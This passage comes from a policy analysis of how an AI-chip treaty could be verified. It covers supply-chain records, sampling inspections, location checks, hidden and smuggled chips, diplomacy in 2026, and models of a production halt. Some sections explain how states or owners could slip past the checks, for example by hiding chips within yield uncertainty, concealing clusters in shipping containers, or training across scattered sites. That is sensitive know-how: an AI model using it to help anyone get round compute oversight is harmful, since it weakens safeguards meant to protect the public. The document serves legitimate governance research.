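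| Processor dies | TSMC records the wafers it starts for each design and the dies that work | A foundry runs extra wafers or lists good dies as scrap |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and its partners record which dies and stacks go into each package, and whether it works | A plant lists a working chip as a failure and sells it |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron record the chips in each server | Someone diverts chips on the way from the packaging plant |
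| Data centre | The operator records the chips in each rack, and inspectors check a sample | An owner declares chips that are really somewhere else |
| Disposal | Inspectors watch the destruction and certify it | An owner reports a working chip as broken |

Most of these checks compare what one company ships with what the next one says it received. Suppose a packaging plant makes a million Blackwell packages, each with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, but reports only 950,000. TSMC's records would show 100,000 extra dies, and the memory makers' records would show 400,000 extra stacks. The plant could claim to have ruined the missing packages, but its yield would seem to have dropped from 98% to 93%, and inspectors would ask to see the scrap.

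Comparing totals is less effective at catching smaller diversions. If inspectors could estimate the yield only to within half a percentage point, a plant could hide about one chip in 200. At about 18 million H100-equivalents a year, that is 90,000, enough for more than 5,000 clusters of 16. To enforce a limit as low as 16 chips, inspectors would have to identify every chip individually and account for every failed one. The draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction. Identifying each chip should be feasible. Ansari notes that NVIDIA already fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory, which can be used to verify the chip's identity electronically.

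Inspectors can often detect missing chips in a data centre by checking a small random sample. If 100 chips are missing from a site declared to hold 10,000, inspectors who check 300 of the declared chips at random have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

Counting HBM would miss AI chips that don't use it, such as Cerebras's chips and Huawei's 950PR. TSMC's die records would cover Cerebras, and inspectors could recognise an AI processor by its large blocks of circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. The 950PR is harder to track because Huawei has it made in China. Hiding an NVIDIA chip would require companies in South Korea, Taiwan and perhaps the United States to falsify their records in the same way, whereas Beijing could order Huawei, SMIC and CXMT to do so, since all three answer to it. Chinese officials could raise a similar concern about NVIDIA's suppliers, which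 are all in countries that depend on the United States for their security.

### Why factory controls weaken as the limit falls

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors must stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find chips that are already hidden. For each task, they ask how small a forbidden cluster can be before the available methods fail.

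Koopmanschap and Barten think factory records would currently be enough for the second task. A fab that can make leading AI chips today is too large and complex to hide. But whether the records are enough depends on how many chips a violation takes and how good they must be. A country that needs 100,000 of the best chips has to build something like a TSMC fab, while a small plant with old machines and a terrible yield could make a hundred mediocre ones. A hundred chips would also be far easier to steal in transit than 100,000.

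Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the search for hidden fabs, since even a small fab is bigger than the data centre it supplies. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that look odd on such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

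The figure of 10,000 comes from one test, in which a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but sites are harder to find when their owners try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

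They also leave out legal and political barriers, which could change their ranking. The United States can look for data centres by satellite without asking anyone, but it can't put inspectors in a Korean memory plant without South Korea's consent.

### Chips in return for compliance

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would start with the countries that already restrict chip exports. Members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that meet the safety rules of a new international AI agency. The proposal is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards.

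The agreement would start with a registry of chips, then add audits of the companies that handle them, then security features on the chips, and finally a ban on sales to countries that don't take part. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from just six companies (NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). The last four owned about 65% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, so the registry would be useful from the start. But without reports from the memory makers, it couldn't be used to check the number of chips against the number of HBM stacks.

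Belfield's proposal relies on countries constantly needing new chips, because old ones soon become uncompetitive. That need is a good incentive while companies are racing each other, but it would be weaker under a fixed ban like MIRI's, because a hidden H100 that can help to train a forbidden model this year can still do so in five years if it hasn't broken down.

The MIRI draft contains a similar reward. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while outsiders could expect to be refused. But the draft's council would start with the United States and China as equals, whereas Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. An agency without China could set common safety rules and keep chips from countries that ignore them, but it couldn't assure Americans that China had slowed down, or assure China that the United States had.

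### What the chips themselves could report

Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are being used for. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to working, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

Physical inspections and cloud companies' billing records are available now. Chip registries and simple location checks could follow fairly soon. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. A network of several dozen such servers might cost less than a million dollars over several years. These checks could show that a chip had left its declared region, but not which building it was in.

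It's much harder to measure how much training a chip has done. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were designed to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Chips could also save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of training to check whether it leads from one copy to the next. Nobody has yet made this method both efficient and secure against clever cheating.

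Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure controls of this kind, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work began in 2026, the chips would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Most forecasts put commercial Chinese EUV machines later than that, so today's concentration could last long enough for the controls to spread, but only if work starts soon. Scher and colleagues hope to retrofit existing chips within one to two years once inspectors know where the chips are.

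Until then, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors, cameras and power meters. Inspectors could also replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones, since training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model does. If these measures didn't give enough certainty, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Chips that are already out there

Tracking new chips would not locate the ones already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI could attribute to particular companies. They think further work would trace many of the rest but still leave about a million unaccounted for. These could form 10,000 clusters of 100, each able to train a forbidden model within a year.

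Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter even if new ones soon vastly outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They propose finding clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, and those above 100 within 100 days. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take two years. Most chips are in large data centres, so most would come under monitoring quickly.

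Smuggled chips would be among the last to be accounted for. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by late 2025. They suggest that governments pay owners who hand over their chips. A Chinese owner would probably also want a promise that the United States wouldn't punish anyone for the original purchase.

If one side suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. However, the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

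China's own chip production raises the same difficulty every year. Huawei's output is less than 4% of NVIDIA's in 2026, but that is still enough for thousands of clusters of 100 H100-equivalents. Under an agreed slowdown, China would have to admit foreign inspectors to SMIC, CXMT and the packaging plants, or stop making AI chips there. The inspectors would learn a lot about how China gets around export controls, so Beijing has a strong reason to refuse them while those controls exist.

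### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching a given level of AI capability takes only a third as much computing each year as it did the year before. If that continued, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. A model that would take five years to train on 16 H100s with today's methods would take less than seven months with the methods of two years from now. Single inventions can also bring sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equal to about two years of progress.

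Detecting training on scattered chips is a related difficulty. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each would have about 1,000 in total. If they worked together without losses, they would reach 10^24 operations in a month. The MIRI draft forbids this, but inspectors could enforce the ban only if they detected the training.

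The draft addresses this by restricting research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. This might well slow progress, since most researchers want legal, well-paid jobs. But a handful of people can work on an algorithm with ordinary computers, and factory records would not reveal their work. Factory monitoring would therefore probably help verify a slowdown for years, but with less certainty each year.

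### Trade secrets

Inspectors need to know each plant's yield to check for missing chips, and yield is one of the most closely guarded secrets in the industry. Production records would also show how much each of TSMC's customers orders and which memory maker is winning NVIDIA's business.

Companies have blocked inspections over such worries before. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. For data centres, Belfield suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Checking only a sample wouldn't work in a fab, where inspectors have to account for the chips that fail.

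A neutral office could collect the yields, do the comparison and tell governments only whether the numbers match. The MIRI draft includes a promise to protect commercial secrets, but it also requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want this because neither government would trust conclusions that it couldn't check. SK Hynix and TSMC would have good reason to object, since the Chinese government would receive their data and supports their competitors.

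### The other governments that would have to agree

Chip tracking would need Taiwan and South Korea to take part from the first day, because they make most of the dies and HBM. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan matter more for preventing new, untracked factories, because those factories would depend on ASML's machines, Zeiss's mirrors and Japanese tools.

The MIRI draft would place heavy demands on these countries without giving them an initial seat on the council. Every sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval. China could therefore block ASML's sales to TSMC, and the United States could block its sales to SMIC. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The treaty would restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, which accounts for much of the research spending at ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA.

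Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join either because they come to understand the danger or because the United States and China can offer rewards and threaten sanctions. Dutch resistance to American export controls suggests that pressure alone would be slow. ASML might benefit, since a treaty could reopen part of the Chinese market. The draft treaty allows the council to admit countries with special influence over AI development, but every new member would get a veto.

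Taiwan is the most delicate case because China claims the island. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's acceptance of international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, even though it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the data from those inspections go to an international agency, whereas under the MIRI draft Taiwan would give Beijing detailed records of its most important industry. Taipei might accept a separate agreement that kept Chinese officials out of TSMC's fabs, but Beijing would then have to trust someone else's count of the chips.

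### Do the export controls make Chinese consent harder?

Belfield lists Chinese objections to the export controls among the reasons China might stay out of an AI agency. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that a register of chips would help the US government choose its next targets. European officials suspect China of using its rare earth licences in the same way. The MIRI draft even counts it as an advantage that chips in a few known places would be easier for other countries to disable.

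The controls have also pushed China to build a supply chain that foreigners can't see into. The longer this continues, the less anyone can learn about China's chip supply by counting chips made at TSMC or SK Hynix.

On the other hand, the controls give the United States something to offer. Under either proposal, if China complied, it could buy chips that it can't legally buy now. The MIRI draft would also end a race in which the United States is ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its disadvantages. The truce over rare earths suggests that each government will ease its own restrictions in exchange for relief from the other's when it sees a benefit.

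The controls probably make China less willing to start talks but give it more to gain from a deal. Which effect is stronger depends on whether China believes the United States would lift the controls, and the reversals over the H20 and H200 have made a promise to do so less credible. New controls during negotiations would make it even less credible, especially if they relied on information China had handed over for monitoring.

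### Diplomacy in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Neither company accepted a limit on training or on the number of chips it may use. The evaluators might one day help check declared data centres, but couldn't find undeclared ones.

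On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments committed to further talks, with the next exchange due by November, but not to any limits, registers or inspections. The next day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

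Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to their treaty, and the dialogue has at most reached the start of it. The first stage consists of joint declarations, early tracking of chips and research into verification. In the second, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other every year where their main data centres are and how much computing power they contain, and would announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only in the third stage. Exchanging lists of the largest data centres would be an easy way to start, because satellite images already show most of them.

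## What a production halt would do at each stage, and how soon

If TSMC stopped packaging AI chips tomorrow, customers would still receive new ones for about two months. If it instead kept packaging but started no new wafers for AI chips, deliveries would last another four to six months. If only ASML's deliveries of EUV machines stopped, chip buyers might not notice for more than a year.

### The stock and its growth

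In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold, counting NVIDIA's sales only up to late October. The total for all of 2025 was about 20 million, three times the total a year earlier. According to a later Epoch AI estimate, described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the stock grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. It was about 12 million in mid-2025, which implies roughly 31 million a year later.

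Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on sales since 2022, was growth of 3.3 times a year (90% confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. That period includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI finds that since 2024 the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrive. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock soon grows at the same rate, so the calculations below use 2.5 times a year for both.

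Epoch AI estimates that these chips go into use one or two quarters after they are sold, which would mean that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025.

### Stopping packaging or wafer starts

If chips already in production reach customers at the usual pace, the stock grows by this factor before deliveries end:

growth = 2.5^(weeks / 52)

Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, with a range of 6 to 10 weeks. If the packaging plants finish the chips already on their lines but start no new ones, the stock grows by 15%. At the older growth rate of 3.3 times a year, it would grow by 20%.

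For processor dies, Epoch AI first assumed 16 weeks between fabrication and shipment, which gives 33%, or 44% at the older rate. Sixteen weeks is probably too short if the halt stops wafer starts. Epoch AI's newer model counts ten weeks from the finished wafer to the sale, and a wafer spends months in the fab before that. ECIA, an American trade association for electronic components, says manufacturing takes 12 weeks on average and more than six months for complex chips, so 26 weeks seems closer for AI chips.

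| What stops | Weeks until sales end | Growth in chips sold | Same, at the older rate | Growth in chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New packages | 8 | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| Wafer starts, short estimate | 16 | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Wafer starts, longer estimate | 26 | 58% | 82% | 99% |

The last column assumes that chips take one quarter to install. On the longer estimate, the computing power in operation would double after the last wafer entered the fab. Governments could shorten these delays by also banning the completion or sale of unfinished chips, but the companies would lose the wafers and memory they had already paid for.

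### Holding output at its 2025 level

Governments might prefer a cap to a complete stop. The stock of AI chips tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so about 13.3 million were added that year. The table shows what would have happened if output had stayed at that annual level.

| End of year | Stock with output capped | Growth in the year | Stock at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 200% | 20 million |
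| 2026 | 33 million | 67% | 50 million |
| 2027 | 47 million | 40% | 125 million |
| 2028 | 60 million | 29% | 313 million |

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) gives a lower projection of about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. It uses the same doubling time but starts from 20 million chips in mid-2026.

It is too late to impose exactly this cap. If the trend continues, the stock will reach about 49 million at the end of 2026. Returning to 2025 output would then increase the stock by 27% in the first year and 21% in the second, and would require chip companies to cut production by more than half.

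The effect also depends on whether the cap counts chips or computing power. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their computing power doubled. A cap on the number of chips would therefore let computing power grow with each generation.

Even a cap on operations per second would miss some improvements. Epoch AI estimates that the chip stock's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks and need a lot of memory, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6 times for operations. By its index, a B300 in one of NVIDIA's rack systems can do eight times as much of this work as an H200. The index is rough, and in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the B300 reached only about half the predicted speed. Epoch AI expects a smaller gain, about 2.2 times, from the first Rubin chips.

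### Stopping only the EUV machines

A stop to EUV deliveries would take much longer to have an effect. TSMC's second Arizona fab should need about nine months to go from its first machines to volume production, and the first wafers would take another six months to become chips on sale. The missing machines would therefore start to reduce the supply of chips after about 15 months. If the trend continued, the stock would have tripled by then.

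After that, TSMC couldn't add EUV machines, but it could still switch wafers from phone chips to AI chips. In 2025, raising AI's share of the wafers at 3 to 5 nm from 12% to 60% would have produced five times as many AI processors. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI already takes just under 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026, so switching all the rest to AI would increase AI's supply of those wafers by only about two thirds.

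Memory would run short first. AI companies already buy nearly all HBM, so to supply more, memory makers would have to convert lines that now make ordinary DRAM. If HBM took a fifth of their wafers, doubling its output would take another fifth and cut the output of ordinary memory by a quarter. SEMI, the chip industry's equipment association, calculates in *From Latency to Reaction* that memory makers gain a clear incentive to start more wafers when HBM reaches 25% of memory revenue. The share was 16% when SEMI did the calculation. An EUV stop would probably raise HBM prices and bring that point closer, so AI chip production could keep growing for some time by taking memory from phones and computers.

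### Stockpiling before a halt

Governments could hardly negotiate a halt in secret, so buyers would rush to order chips before it began. Packaging and HBM are already scarce, so the rush would mainly change who gets the chips. Designers could get more processor wafers, though, by paying phone makers for their places in the production queue, and could store the dies.

At the end of 2025, the world's fabs made about 213,000 wafers a month in the 5 nm family, which includes the process for NVIDIA's B300. At 50,000 wafers per million chips, one month's output would be enough for 4.3 million B300s, or about 11 million H100-equivalents. Finishing them would take nearly $15 billion worth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than the world produced in the last quarter of 2025, so the dies would have to wait for memory. If a halt banned only wafer starts, NVIDIA could still package those dies later.

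Companies also hold ordinary inventory. In January 2026 NVIDIA had finished goods that cost it $8.8 billion. If three quarters of that was GPUs at $6,400 each, it had about a million of them, equivalent to up to 2.6 million H100s. The H100-equivalent total is probably lower, because Reuters reported that NVIDIA was holding about 700,000 of the less powerful H200s. Some of the rest would have been sold within the eight weeks already counted.

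### How long the chips last

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, because new ones have greatly outnumbered them. In a halt that would no longer be true. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an NVIDIA chip at three to six years. If the stock has grown 2.5 times a year and every chip lasts exactly L years, the share still working t years after the last delivery is:

share left = 1 − 2.5^(−(L − t))

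| Years after the last delivery | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 97% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% |

The stock would shrink slowly at first because about 60% of the chips are less than a year old. The longer lifetime is more realistic in a halt. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do the same job with less electricity, but they would have little reason to if they couldn't buy replacements.

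If production were capped at 13.3 million H100-equivalents a year, retirements would eventually match new chips. The stock would then level off at about 40 million if chips lasted three years, or about 80 million if they lasted six.

### Starting production again

TSMC had all its machines running again three days after the 2024 earthquake. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, took about six weeks to return to normal after a winter storm cut its power in February 2021. Both companies had staff and suppliers ready to help. A fab left idle for a year would lose some of its engineers and might need months to restore its yield, but there is no good precedent for idling a leading fab that long.

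The delays that make a halt slow to take effect also slow down anyone who breaks it. A country that restarted packaging with stored dies and HBM could have new chips in about two months. Starting from blank wafers would take about half a year, plus the time to get the fab working. Stopping packaging cuts supply sooner, while stopping wafer starts gives other countries more warning of a breach. A halt at both stages would have both advantages, provided inspectors also accounted for stored dies and HBM.

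### Larger training runs on the same chips

AI developers could keep training larger models after chip deliveries ended. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. The table shows what larger groups of chips could do at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. The figures for the developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

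| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4's run | Operations in 90 days, compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic | 700,000 | 21 days | 4 times |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 8 days | 11 times |
| Five leading developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 2.4 days | 38 times |

Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run 38 times as large as Grok 4's would come a little over two years after it. Some of that time has already passed, and newer models may have used more computing than Grok 4 did.

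Pooling chips would interrupt other work, because most of them are already in use. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers. In 2024 it used most of its research computing for experiments and less for final training runs. It could train a much larger model by diverting chips from this work, but it would lose revenue and learn less from experiments. Competing companies would also have to share their chips, and linking distant sites would waste some of the computing power. Even so, a government that wanted a bigger run could requisition or rent other companies' chips, since the five developers together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

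### Algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

A frozen stock would therefore still gain in what it can do. The last column below shows how much of the combined growth from more chips and better algorithms a complete halt would remove, counted in doublings:

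share removed = ln 2.5 / (ln 2.5 + ln yearly gain from algorithms)

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain in two years | Share of growth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 61% |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 47% |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 36% |

On the central estimate, two years of algorithmic progress would make a fixed stock of 31 million H100-equivalents as useful for training as 250 million would be with today's methods.

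A halt may slow AI progress more than Ho and colleagues' trend suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the inventions of that period on small models and found much smaller gains than the trend implied. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing power used. If other inventions work the same way, developers would gain less from them once they could no longer increase their computing power. Developers also need chips to test new ideas, so research would slow down too.

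The cost of running finished models has fallen even faster. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Part of this decline comes from cheaper hardware, and a halt would end that part. But if developers still found ways to serve customers with fewer chips, that would free chips for training.
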